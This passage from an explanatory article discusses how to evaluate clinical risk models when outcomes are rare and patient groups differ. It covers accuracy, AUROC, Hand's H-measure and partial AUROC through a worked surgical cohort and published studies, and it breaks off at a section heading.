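# Performance measures for clinical risk models when outcomes are rare and patient groups are unequal

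## Risk predictions, rare outcomes and what a performance measure is for

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and the planned operation, and returns the probability that the patient has or will develop a certain health outcome. Statisticians call that outcome the event, and it may be an undiagnosed cancer, a readmission to hospital, or death within 30 days of surgery. Some models are regression equations with a dozen inputs and others are neural networks that take whole electrocardiograms as input, but they all return a number between 0 and 1.

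Before a hospital relies on such a model, someone has to test its predictions on patients whose outcomes are already known. Performance measures summarize the results in a few numbers. The most familiar is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Any such measure is hard to interpret on medical data, because events are often rare and patient groups differ in size and risk. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and clinicians disagree about how well the AUROC handles these conditions and about which measures should replace or accompany it.

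### From a probability to a flag

Risk predictions are routine in emergency laparotomy, which is urgent surgery for conditions such as a perforated or blocked bowel. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025) covers 23,560 patients in England and Wales, of whom 8.1% died within 30 days. Staff formally assessed the risk of death before surgery for 81.3% of all patients. The audit has its own risk score, which since 2023 has required 13 facts about the patient, down from 22.

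In Australia, the national *Emergency Laparotomy Clinical Care Standard* (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2026) ties particular actions to a patient's predicted risk of death. At 5% or more, a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist should be in the operating theatre. At 10% or more, the team should also talk to a consultant intensivist about sending the patient straight to critical care after the operation. Each of these percentages is a decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which staff flag a patient for some action.

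Where a threshold should sit depends on how bad an unnecessary intervention is compared with a missed case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for every one that reaches a patient with the event. In general, a threshold *t* corresponds to odds of *t*/(1 − *t*), so acting at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, means accepting up to 19. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from different countries gave answers from 5% to 40% when they discussed how high that probability should be before a surgeon chooses the more extensive operation. That range reflects differences in medical judgement, and Van Calster and colleagues reject the common practice of using a statistic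 to set the threshold instead.

A high-risk flag also discards most of the model's output. *Beyond high-risk (2023)*, an analysis of the British audit, notes that the audit reports patients with predicted risks of 5% and 50% under the same heading, although they are very different. The Australian Commission's companion guide, *Emergency Laparotomy Clinical Care Standard Information for clinicians* (2026), warns that the predicted risk itself may be too high or too low for an individual, and advises doctors to treat frail patients as high-risk whatever the calculator shows.

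### A worked cohort

Suppose a group of hospitals runs a model on 10,000 surgical patients and flags everyone whose predicted risk of death within 30 days is 5% or more. This invented cohort is the worked example from here on. Its patients fall into a large group A and a small group B, which could be two ethnic groups, or residents of a city and the surrounding countryside.

After thirty days, each patient falls into one of four cells. Those who died are true positives if the model flagged them and false negatives if it did not. Those who survived are false positives (false alarms) if the model flagged them and true negatives if it did not. The four counts make up the confusion matrix, which the table gives for each group and for the whole cohort, along with the rates calculated from it.

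| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Event rate | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Flagged, died (true positives) | 144 | 24 | 168 |
| Not flagged, died (false negatives) | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Flagged, survived (false positives) | 882 | 96 | 978 |
| Not flagged, survived (true negatives) | 7,938 | 864 | 8,802 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 60.0% | 76.4% |
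| False-positive rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 14.0% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 88.8% | 89.7% |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 168 of 220, or 76.4%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom it flags, 978 of 9,780. Positive predictive value (PPV), also known as precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the event, 168 of 1,146. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly (true positives plus true negatives), 8,970 of 10,000.

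Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, and people mix them up. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction, while PPV is calculated among flagged patients, and the doctor does know who is flagged. In this cohort, a surgeon can expect about one in seven flagged patients to die. The 52 patients who died without a flag affect sensitivity but not PPV.

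### Two kinds of imbalance

In machine learning, class imbalance means that far fewer patients have the event than do not. Here, 220 patients die and 9,780 survive. Group imbalance means that groups of patients differ in size, event rate, or both. Group A is nine times as large as group B, and patients in B die at twice the rate. Either imbalance can occur without the other. A rare complication might affect two equally large groups at the same rate, and a common one might occur in a population where one group is tiny.

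Because of group imbalance, figures for the whole cohort mostly describe group A, which accounts for 180 of the 220 deaths. The overall sensitivity of 76.4% is therefore much closer to A's 80% than to B's 60%. Class imbalance limits the evidence, since even 10,000 patients yield only 220 deaths. When both are present, the smaller group has little influence on the overall figures, and its own results are imprecise. B's sensitivity is based on only 40 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 74%. Early guidance on testing prediction models recommended at least 100 to 200 events, which the whole cohort has but group B falls far short of.

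Van Calster and colleagues argue that class imbalance does not show how to weigh errors, because a rare event is not necessarily more harmful to miss. The harm from an error depends on the decision at hand, not on how common the event is in the population. With the same 2.2% death rate, the decision could be whether to take a minor precaution, such as a second set of observations overnight, or whether to cancel the operation. The sensible risk threshold would differ greatly between the two.

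### Why accuracy fails

An accuracy of 89.7% is lower than that of a rule that ignores the patients and predicts that nobody will die. That rule is right about all 9,780 survivors and misses all 220 deaths, so its accuracy is 97.8%.

The gap follows from simple bookkeeping. Compared with the empty rule, the model gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so the difference in accuracy is

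(true positives − false positives) / patients = (168 − 978) / 10,000 = −8.1 percentage points.

A model can therefore beat the empty rule on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct (a PPV above 50%). This will hardly ever happen with a threshold of 5%, which is meant to pick out patients with a risk of 6%, 10% or 20%, most of whom will live. Accuracy gives a missed death and a false alarm the same weight, although choosing a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms to catch one death.

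The same problem arose in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment, an episode recounted in *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996). Finley's 2,803 forecasts included 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% were right. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases and required no study of the weather. As in the surgical cohort, the difference in accuracy is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms, divided by the total number of forecasts. Here that is (28 − 72) / 2,803, a loss of 1.6 percentage points compared with always forecasting "no tornado".

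That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.523 for Finley and zero for anyone who never forecasts a tornado. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, possibly the first attempt to work out mathematically what a weather forecast is worth. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William B. Hazen stopped the army's forecasts in 1887 because he believed they would do more harm than the tornadoes. That was a judgement about the consequences of forecasting, so the percentage of correct forecasts could not have supported or refuted it.

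Medical authors still have to repeat Gilbert's warning. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, notes that in screening programmes a model that assigns every patient to the majority class has high accuracy but no clinical value. Accuracy can also hide differences between groups. In the worked cohort, it is 89.8% in group A and 88.8% in group B, but the model misses one death in five in A and two in five in B. Because deaths are rare in both groups, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model classifies survivors.

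### Adequate for what?

A performance measure is adequate if it suits the purpose someone is using it for, so a good measure for one purpose can be unsuitable for another. Performance measures for clinical prediction models commonly serve three purposes.

To compare models, for instance to see whether a new one predicts better than an old one, researchers need to test both on the same patients. Differences in case mix (the spread of patient types and risks in the data) can change the measured performance even when the models are equally good.

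When a hospital decides whether to use a model, the alternative is often to have no model and treat everyone alike. The right choice depends on what staff will do with the predictions. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, recommends first asking which decision a tool changes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after hospitals adopt it and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, and those patients die because they were not treated, the predictions will look accurate.

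Hospitals, regulators and patients also want to know whether a model that works overall works for the people in group B. Checking this requires figures for each group, probably of several kinds. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, concludes that no single metric is enough.

Van Calster and colleagues divide performance measures into five domains in their survey, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025).

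- Discrimination, which in statistics has nothing to do with prejudice, is how well the predicted risks rank patients with the event above those without it.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates, so that about 2 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 2% should have the event.
- Overall performance is the distance between the probabilities and what actually happened, coded as 0 or 1, and it depends on discrimination and calibration together.
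- Classification is how well the flags at a given threshold match the outcomes, and accuracy, sensitivity and PPV all belong here.
- Clinical utility is whether acting on the flags leads to better decisions on average once the harms of both errors count, and its usual measure is net benefit.

They then put 32 measures through two tests. The first is whether a measure is proper, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the true ones. A proper measure is strictly proper if only the true probabilities reach the best expected score, and semi-proper if some wrong ones can tie with them.

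Nobody knows a real patient's true probability, so Van Calster and colleagues used a simulation to show how a performance measure can rank distorted probabilities above the true ones. They specified a true model, generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients with an event rate of about 30%, and compared the true probabilities with ten altered versions at a threshold of 10%. The true probabilities had an accuracy of 0.408. The highest accuracy, 0.737, came from a version that pushed every probability below 50% towards zero and every other one towards one. After that distortion, only patients with a true risk of at least 50% remain above the 10% threshold, which in effect raises the threshold to 50%. That cut-off makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and accuracy is highest there because it gives the two errors equal weight.

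Something similar happened with real patients. In 894 women with an ovarian tumour, ADNEX gave probabilities that were too low on average, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a simple regression. Accuracy at the 10% threshold then fell from 79.4% to 69.1%, because more women with benign tumours were now above the threshold. They tested the correction on the same women they had used to make it. If anything, that should have made the corrected version look better than it was, but accuracy still wrongly made it look worse than the original.

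The second test is focus. A measure should either describe only statistical performance or account for consequences by weighing false positives and false negatives according to the decision. Accuracy is purely statistical, so it passes this test, but it fails the first. Of the 32 measures, seventeen pass both tests and fourteen pass one. Only the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and leaves out the true negatives, passes neither.

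None of the eleven classification measures is proper at the thresholds doctors normally have reason to use. Clinicians find these measures easy to grasp, and Van Calster and colleagues still accept two pairs of them as description alongside better measures: sensitivity with specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), or PPV with its counterpart for unflagged patients. Other groups have not adopted their view. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic research, still lists accuracy among the common metrics. It also describes F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, another summary of the confusion matrix, as particularly important when the data are imbalanced.

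## AUROC: what it measures and what cannot change it

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...* (2013) that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using it by the early 2010s. It is appealing because it is a single number, calculating it requires no choice of threshold, and two researchers with the same data will get the same answer.

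### Two definitions, one number

Each decision threshold gives a model one sensitivity and one false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under this curve.

In an example with five patients, a model gave the two who died risks of 0.30 and 0.08, and the three who survived risks of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Lowering the threshold past each predicted risk flags one more patient.

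| Threshold | Newly flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.30 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | A patient who died | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | A survivor | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.08 | A patient who died | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | A survivor | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.02 | A survivor | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve consists of three columns, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 1/2, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 5/6, or about 0.83.

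The other definition pairs each patient who died with each survivor, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. There are six pairs here. The patient who died at 0.30 is above all three survivors. The patient who died at 0.08 is above two of them and below the survivor at 0.10. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is again 5/6.

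The two methods agree because the curve moves one step to the right for each survivor, and its height at that step is the share of deaths that the model ranked above that survivor. Adding up the columns therefore counts the correct pairs. A tie counts as half a pair, so if the survivor at 0.10 had been at 0.08, tying with a death, the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 0.92.

A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every event above every non-event has an AUROC of 1. Medical papers often call AUROC the c statistic, where c stands for concordance. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. In practice, surgeons see patients one at a time, before anyone knows whether the tumour is malignant, rather than picking out the malignant tumour from a pair.

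### Rescaling the risks and changing the event rate

Dividing all five predicted risks by ten gives the patients who died risks of 0.030 and 0.008, and the survivors risks of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.002. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. Any other change that keeps the order, such as squaring every risk, also leaves the AUROC unchanged.

At a threshold of 5%, however, the original predictions flag four of the five patients and the rescaled ones flag none. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX. If its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would be advised against the more extensive operation. They class the AUROC as semi-proper because predictions that distort the true probabilities but preserve their ranking have the same AUROC as the true probabilities.

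The event rate can also change without affecting the AUROC. If we replace each survivor in the example with ten identical ones, there are 2 deaths among 32 patients, and the event rate falls from 40% to about 6%. The number of pairs rises to 60, of which 50 are correct, so the AUROC remains 0.83. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect when events are rare or how a measure of ranking should behave.

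The result holds only if the new survivors have the same spread of predicted risks as the old ones, and any new deaths have the same spread as the old deaths. Two hospitals with different death rates seldom meet this condition, because whatever makes deaths more common at one of them, such as older or sicker patients, usually changes the predicted risks of its survivors too. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that centres with very different event rates may well differ in case mix.

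Whether the condition holds may depend on the direction of causation, as van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms. A stroke looks much the same on a brain scan at a general hospital and at a specialist stroke centre, even if strokes are more common among the centre's patients. A model developed at one should therefore have the same AUROC at the other, but its predicted probabilities will be wrong. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics produce the outcome. Hospitals differ in their patients' characteristics, so the AUROC can change between them even if the predicted probabilities remain accurate.

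To test this, van Amsterdam used 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models and compared each model's AUROC in the original publication with its AUROC on new patients. The variance of the change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. Real diagnostic models also mix symptoms with causes such as age, and diseases can look different where they are more common. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity was associated with the event rate in about a third of cases.

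### Case mix

The confusion matrix for the worked cohort gives only one point on the ROC curve, a sensitivity of 76.4% at a false-positive rate of 10%. If the predicted risks, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width among the patients who died and among those who survived, that point implies an AUROC of 0.92.

Now add 10,000 healthy patients who come in for minor procedures. None of them dies, and the model ranks all of them below every patient who did die. The original cohort had 220 × 9,780 pairs, 92% of them correct. The newcomers add 220 × 10,000 pairs, all of them correct, so the new AUROC is

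(0.92 × 9,780 + 10,000) / 19,780 = 0.96.

The original patients have the same predictions and flags as before, and the same 52 die without a flag. The false-positive rate has dropped from 10% to 4.9% because the denominator now includes 10,000 more survivors who are easy to identify. The new figure correctly describes the larger population, in which deaths really are easier to tell from survivors, but it isn't evidence of a better model.

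Case mix affects the AUROC even when two hospitals have the same event rate and every predicted risk is correct. Suppose each hospital operates on 2,000 patients. At the first, half the patients have a 1% risk of death and half have a 19% risk. At the second, the two halves have risks of 5% and 15%. Both hospitals have 200 deaths, but the AUROC is 0.75 at the first and 0.64 at the second, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank, however good the model is.

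The effect shows up in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis of a coronary heart disease model across several pooled studies, in which the AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. The article also reports that, across 364 general practices, the AUROC of QRISK2, a British model of cardiovascular risk, was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers. A narrower case mix could explain that, but so could weaker links between the risk factors and the disease in those populations.

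To distinguish between the two explanations, *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends calculating the AUROC expected in the new population if the model were correct, which requires only the predicted risks. In the second hospital above, the expected AUROC is 0.64. If the observed AUROC were also 0.64, case mix would account for the whole drop from 0.75. If it were 0.58, the remaining gap of 0.06 would suggest that the model fits these patients badly.

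The way researchers select records can also change the case mix. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, consider outcomes that a clinician has to establish by reading each record, such as a spinal fracture described in a radiology report. To find enough cases, a team might oversample records that contain a keyword or billing code that suggests the outcome. In their example, where the event rate is 10%, this yields 134 cases from 500 records, whereas a random sample would need 1,340 records. However, the keyword is related to the model's inputs as well as to the outcome, so an AUROC calculated on such a sample is typically biased. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of selection can correct the bias. Oversampling on the outcome alone would not bias the AUROC, since it changes only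 the event rate.

### Thresholds nobody would use

The AUROC is also the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Half of the weight therefore falls on thresholds that would flag more than half of the patients without the event.

In the worked cohort, the false-positive rate is below 10% at every threshold above 5%. Sensitivity at these thresholds is at most 76.4%, so they contribute at most 0.1 × 0.764 = 0.076 to the AUROC of 0.92. Most of the AUROC therefore comes from thresholds below 5%. Users of the Australian standard for emergency laparotomy would never apply those, because its thresholds are 5% and 10%.

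This matters most when two ROC curves cross, because the model with the larger area may then be worse at every threshold under consideration. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) reports that crossing is common among models of similar quality. It cites a comparison on ten datasets, in which a single method was best along the whole curve for only one dataset.

Hand's main objection goes further. Suppose a false alarm costs *c* and a missed event costs 1 − *c*, and write *π* for the event rate. At a given threshold, the average cost per patient is

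*c* × (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate + (1 − *c*) × *π* × (1 − sensitivity).

If the predicted probabilities are right, the cheapest threshold is *c* itself, so *c* = 0.05 gives the 5% threshold with its odds of 1 to 19. When nobody knows *c* in advance, a natural solution is to average the lowest achievable cost over a range of plausible values. Hand proved that the AUROC amounts to an average of this kind, in which each value of *c* has a weight equal to the share of patients to whom the model gives that risk:

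average cost = 2*π*(1 − *π*)(1 − AUROC).

This is because weighting by patients turns the misclassification loss into a count of wrongly ordered pairs. Among patients with a predicted risk of *t*, a share *t* have the event, so the false-alarm part of the loss counts, for each event, the non-events ranked above it. The missed-event part counts, for each non-event, the events ranked below it. Together, the two parts count each wrongly ordered pair twice.

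The weights come from the model, even though the harm of missing a death doesn't depend on which software made the prediction. Suppose one model gives all surgical patients a risk between 1% and 4%, and another gives the same patients risks from 0.1% to 60%. On Hand's reading, the AUROC of the first model weights a missed death as between 24 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, while the AUROC of the second includes cases in which the false alarm is worse. Hand compares using AUROC in this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then declaring the one with the larger number taller.

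### The H-measure and the case for the defence

Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses the same weights for all models. It averages a model's lowest achievable loss over a fixed distribution of *c*, divides by the same average for a model that cannot tell the two outcomes apart, and subtracts the result from 1. The score ranges from 0 for such a model to 1 for a perfect one.

AUROC and H can rank the same two models in opposite orders. When Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers, the second had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models were poor and the differences were tiny, so the example does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

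Someone still has to choose the weights, and Hand advises researchers to use their own knowledge of the problem and to report a standard version as well. The original standard version used Beta(2,2), a symmetrical distribution that peaks where the two errors are equally bad. This is a strange choice for the worked cohort because it puts less than 3% of the weight on thresholds of 10% or lower. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with a distribution that peaks at the event rate, which raises that share to about 18%. But tying the weights to the event rate assumes that rarer events are worse to miss, and Van Calster and colleagues reject that assumption.

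Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended the AUROC on two grounds. The first, which is undisputed, is that the share of correctly ordered pairs means the same thing for every model. The second is that Hand's paradox arises only if users always pick the best threshold for their costs, which is optimistic because they may not know how and the best threshold may differ between datasets. If the threshold is instead the predicted risk of a randomly chosen patient, whatever the costs, and all values of *c* are equally likely, the expected cost is a linear function of the AUROC, under the same assumptions for every model.

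A drawback of this defence is that, if thresholds are random, even a model that ranks every patient correctly incurs a substantial loss, because many of the thresholds are bad. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) replied that the difficulty does not depend on misclassification costs. The AUROC is also a linear function of the average share of patients classified correctly when thresholds are drawn from the model's own predictions. They argued that it makes no sense to expect a 90% threshold for a logistic regression but rule it out for a random forest.

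Hand and Anagnostopoulos allowed one exception. When a clinic can investigate only a fixed share of patients, it will take those with the highest predicted risks, and the cutoff risk will properly differ between models. The AUROC is coherent in that setting if nobody yet knows the share. Even then, it treats flagging 1% of patients and flagging 99% as equally likely, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider seldom if ever appropriate.

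By this point the two sides agree on the mathematics, which Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later generalized by matching each common performance measure to a way of choosing thresholds. Whether the AUROC suits a particular clinic depends on how the clinic selects patients. It works reasonably well for a hospital that has four free critical care beds and gives them to the patients ranked highest. Hand's objection still holds for a hospital that sends for a consultant whenever the risk reaches 5%, because that decision depends on the predicted probability rather than the rank. He objects to treating the AUROC as a summary of how well decisions turn out. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC but do not use it that way. They hold that a measure of discrimination was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors, and that no value of it is high enough to show that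 a model is useful.

### Cutting off part of the curve

A simpler way to deal with irrelevant thresholds is to use the partial AUROC, which measures only part of the area, usually up to some maximum false-positive rate. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) notes the common view that this early part of the curve matters much more in practice, but describes the partial AUROC as unsatisfying because someone has to choose that maximum.

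For the five patients, the average sensitivity depends heavily on the range chosen. It is 0.50 up to a false-positive rate of 1/3, 0.75 up to 2/3, and 0.83 over the whole curve. Other versions of the partial AUROC set a minimum sensitivity or limit both axes. The concordant partial AUROC limits both, but *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) points out that its users must still specify the bounds.

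Van Calster and colleagues object to setting limits on sensitivity or the false-positive rate. The risk threshold that delivers at least 90% sensitivity depends on the event rate and on the specificity, and the same is true of a cap on false positives. In the worked cohort, a 10% cap allows thresholds of 5% and above. After the 10,000 healthy patients join, the 5% threshold has a false-positive rate of only 4.9%, so the same cap now allows lower thresholds, even though the judged harm of a false alarm has not changed. The partial AUROC also loses the simple interpretation in terms of pairs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that Hand's objection still applies, because the model's own predictions still determine the weights within the chosen range.

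Flores and colleagues propose limiting the range of risk thresholds instead, and averaging the loss from errors over that range with the same weights for every model. They tested this on breast cancer predictions. Experts disagree about when to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and suggest risk thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. A logistic regression that included breast density had the highest AUROC, 0.606. A machine-learning model tuned to a 2% threshold had an AUROC of 0.591, and its probabilities were much worse over the full range of thresholds from 0 to 1. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, its average loss was about 18% lower than the logistic regression's.

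## Does a rare outcome make AUROC misleading?

Many researchers advise against the AUROC when few patients have the event, because they think it makes models look better than they are. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. When an outcome is rare, patients without the event vastly outnumber patients with it.
2. Even a small false-positive rate then produces many false alarms.
3. Clinicians care how many false alarms they have to deal with for each true case.
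4. A high AUROC therefore overstates the model's performance.

The first half of this is arithmetic. With *π* for the event rate, as before,

PPV = sensitivity × *π* / (sensitivity × *π* + false-positive rate × (1 − *π*)).

In the worked cohort, group A has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. This example applies those figures to 10,000 patients at three event rates.

| Event rate | Events | True positives | False positives | PPV | False alarms per true case |
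|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 995 | 4% | 25 |

All three rows correspond to the same point on the ROC curve. At the same sensitivity, a PPV of 50% requires a false-positive rate of 20% when the event rate is 20%, but only 0.4% when the event rate is 0.5%. On a printed ROC plot, a false-positive rate of 0.4% is almost indistinguishable from the left-hand edge.

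The same thing happens with real models. For example, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a surgical model predicting death within 30 days, but only about one in nine of the patients it flagged died in that time.

How much this matters depends on what clinicians do when the model flags a patient. *Integration of feature vectors from raw laboratory, medication and procedure names* (2022) argues for a high PPV because, if a model changes the decision to operate, many patients will get the wrong treatment unless nearly all its flags are right. But a surgeon who calls in a consultant at a 5% risk accepts up to 19 false alarms per death, and the middle row has only six.

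Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace the argument to an aside in a much-cited paper by Davis and Goadrich. Davis and Goadrich warned that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other, since a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the false-positive rate. They offered no data for this, but the warning spread to textbooks and the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package.

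Clinicians have raised this concern too. A team at Google reported an AUROC of 95% for predictions of death in hospital made 24 hours after admission. In *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, Pinker (2018) objected that the clinical meaning of this figure was unclear. In December 2025, surgeons in Kyoto asked the developers of a model for death after stomach removal why they had relied on the ROC curve when only 1.2% of patients died. They suggested in their letter, *Further Detail Concerning the Deep Learning Model for Mortality After Total Gastrectomy* (Goto, Fujita and colleagues, 2025), that a precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity, might be more informative.

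### The critics' evidence

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and the other with five. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% in both sets has a PPV of 60% in the first and 33% in the second, but the ROC plot is the same for both. They blame "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity" by readers, who see a high specificity and assume that most flagged cases must be positive. They do not dispute the plot's accuracy.

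Critics also object that two models can have the same AUROC even when one performs much better among the patients ranked at highest risk. If a clinic can follow up only a few patients, only the top ranks matter.

In *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) used a Massachusetts registry of aortic valve replacements. Their main analysis covered 6,472 patients who had no other heart procedure at the same time. Of these, 1.8% died within 30 days and 5.3% within a year. They fitted several algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and a weighted combination of all the methods. The AUROCs were moderate, accuracy was high and false-positive rates were below 1%. But every algorithm had a sensitivity below 7%, meaning it missed more than 93% of the deaths. In simulations, AUROCs above 0.90 also came with low sensitivity.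 They concluded that clinical studies should not rely mainly on AUROC or accuracy.

In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, the most recent and largest of these studies, Ventura and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,018 patients admitted with COVID-19 to 41 Brazilian hospitals. They trained one model to predict kidney replacement therapy (dialysis started in hospital), which 9.5% of patients needed, and another to predict death in hospital, which happened to 18.0%.

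The kidney model had an AUROC of 0.928, but its sensitivity was only 37.2%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the patients who went on to need dialysis. Its PPV was 53.9%. Ventura and colleagues point out that in a hospital without a dialysis service, the missed patients could lose the chance of an early transfer. The model for death performed better, with an AUROC of 0.945, a sensitivity of 71.8% and a PPV of 72.5%.

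### What a 50% threshold does

Both medical studies calculated sensitivity at a threshold that few clinicians would choose for these outcomes. Ventura and colleagues flagged patients with a predicted risk above 50%, both to compare models directly and because this threshold had performed consistently in preliminary analyses. Adhikari and colleagues used the threshold that gave each algorithm the highest accuracy. Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, so this threshold is also 50% when the predicted probabilities are correct.

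Very few patients reach a 50% risk of a rare event, however good the model is. Suppose that every predicted probability is correct and that the risks follow the same kind of bell curves as in the previous section. With an event rate of 1.8%, a 50% threshold would catch only about 10% of the deaths at an AUROC of 0.90, and fewer than 1% at an AUROC of 0.80. Even a model with perfect probabilities would therefore be expected to have sensitivities as low as those in the valve registry. Adhikari and colleagues also found poor calibration, which the choice of threshold does not explain.

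For the Brazilian patients, the same calculation gives an expected sensitivity of about 48% for kidney replacement therapy and 68% for death. The actual figures were 37% and 72%. Applying one threshold to two event rates therefore explains only part of the difference in sensitivity. If both models had the same AUROC, the event rates would produce a gap of 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 35.

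Ventura and colleagues also report the kidney model's results at lower thresholds. The false-positive rates here are one minus their figures for specificity.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.2% | 3.4% | 53.9% |
| 40% | 44.2% | 4.4% | 51.1% |
| 30% | 56.3% | 6.4% | 48.0% |
| 20% | 70.1% | 9.0% | 44.9% |
| 10% | 83.7% | 13.2% | 40.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% reduces the share of patients needing dialysis whom the model misses from 63% to 16%, so the 50% threshold causes about three-quarters of the misses. In every 1,000 admissions, the model would find about 44 more patients who need dialysis but also raise about 89 more false alarms. That is about two false alarms for each extra patient found, while a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine. Kidney specialists should decide whether 10% is right, but a hospital that has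 to arrange transfers early would surely want a threshold well below 50%.

Some of the shortfall does come from the model. If its probabilities were correct, the average risk among patients above the 50% threshold would be well above 50%, because some of them would have risks of 70% or 90%. Only 53.9% of them needed dialysis, which suggests that the model's high predictions were too high. The AUROC cannot show this, whether the outcome is rare or common.

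Ventura and colleagues also argue that the AUROC barely changes when a model gets worse. One of their attempts to rebalance the training data made the model for predicting death much worse. Its F1 score fell from 0.721 to 0.345, while its AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.809. They call the drop in AUROC modest, but it means that the share of pairs the model ranked in the wrong order more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.1%.

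### Does rarity inflate the ranking?

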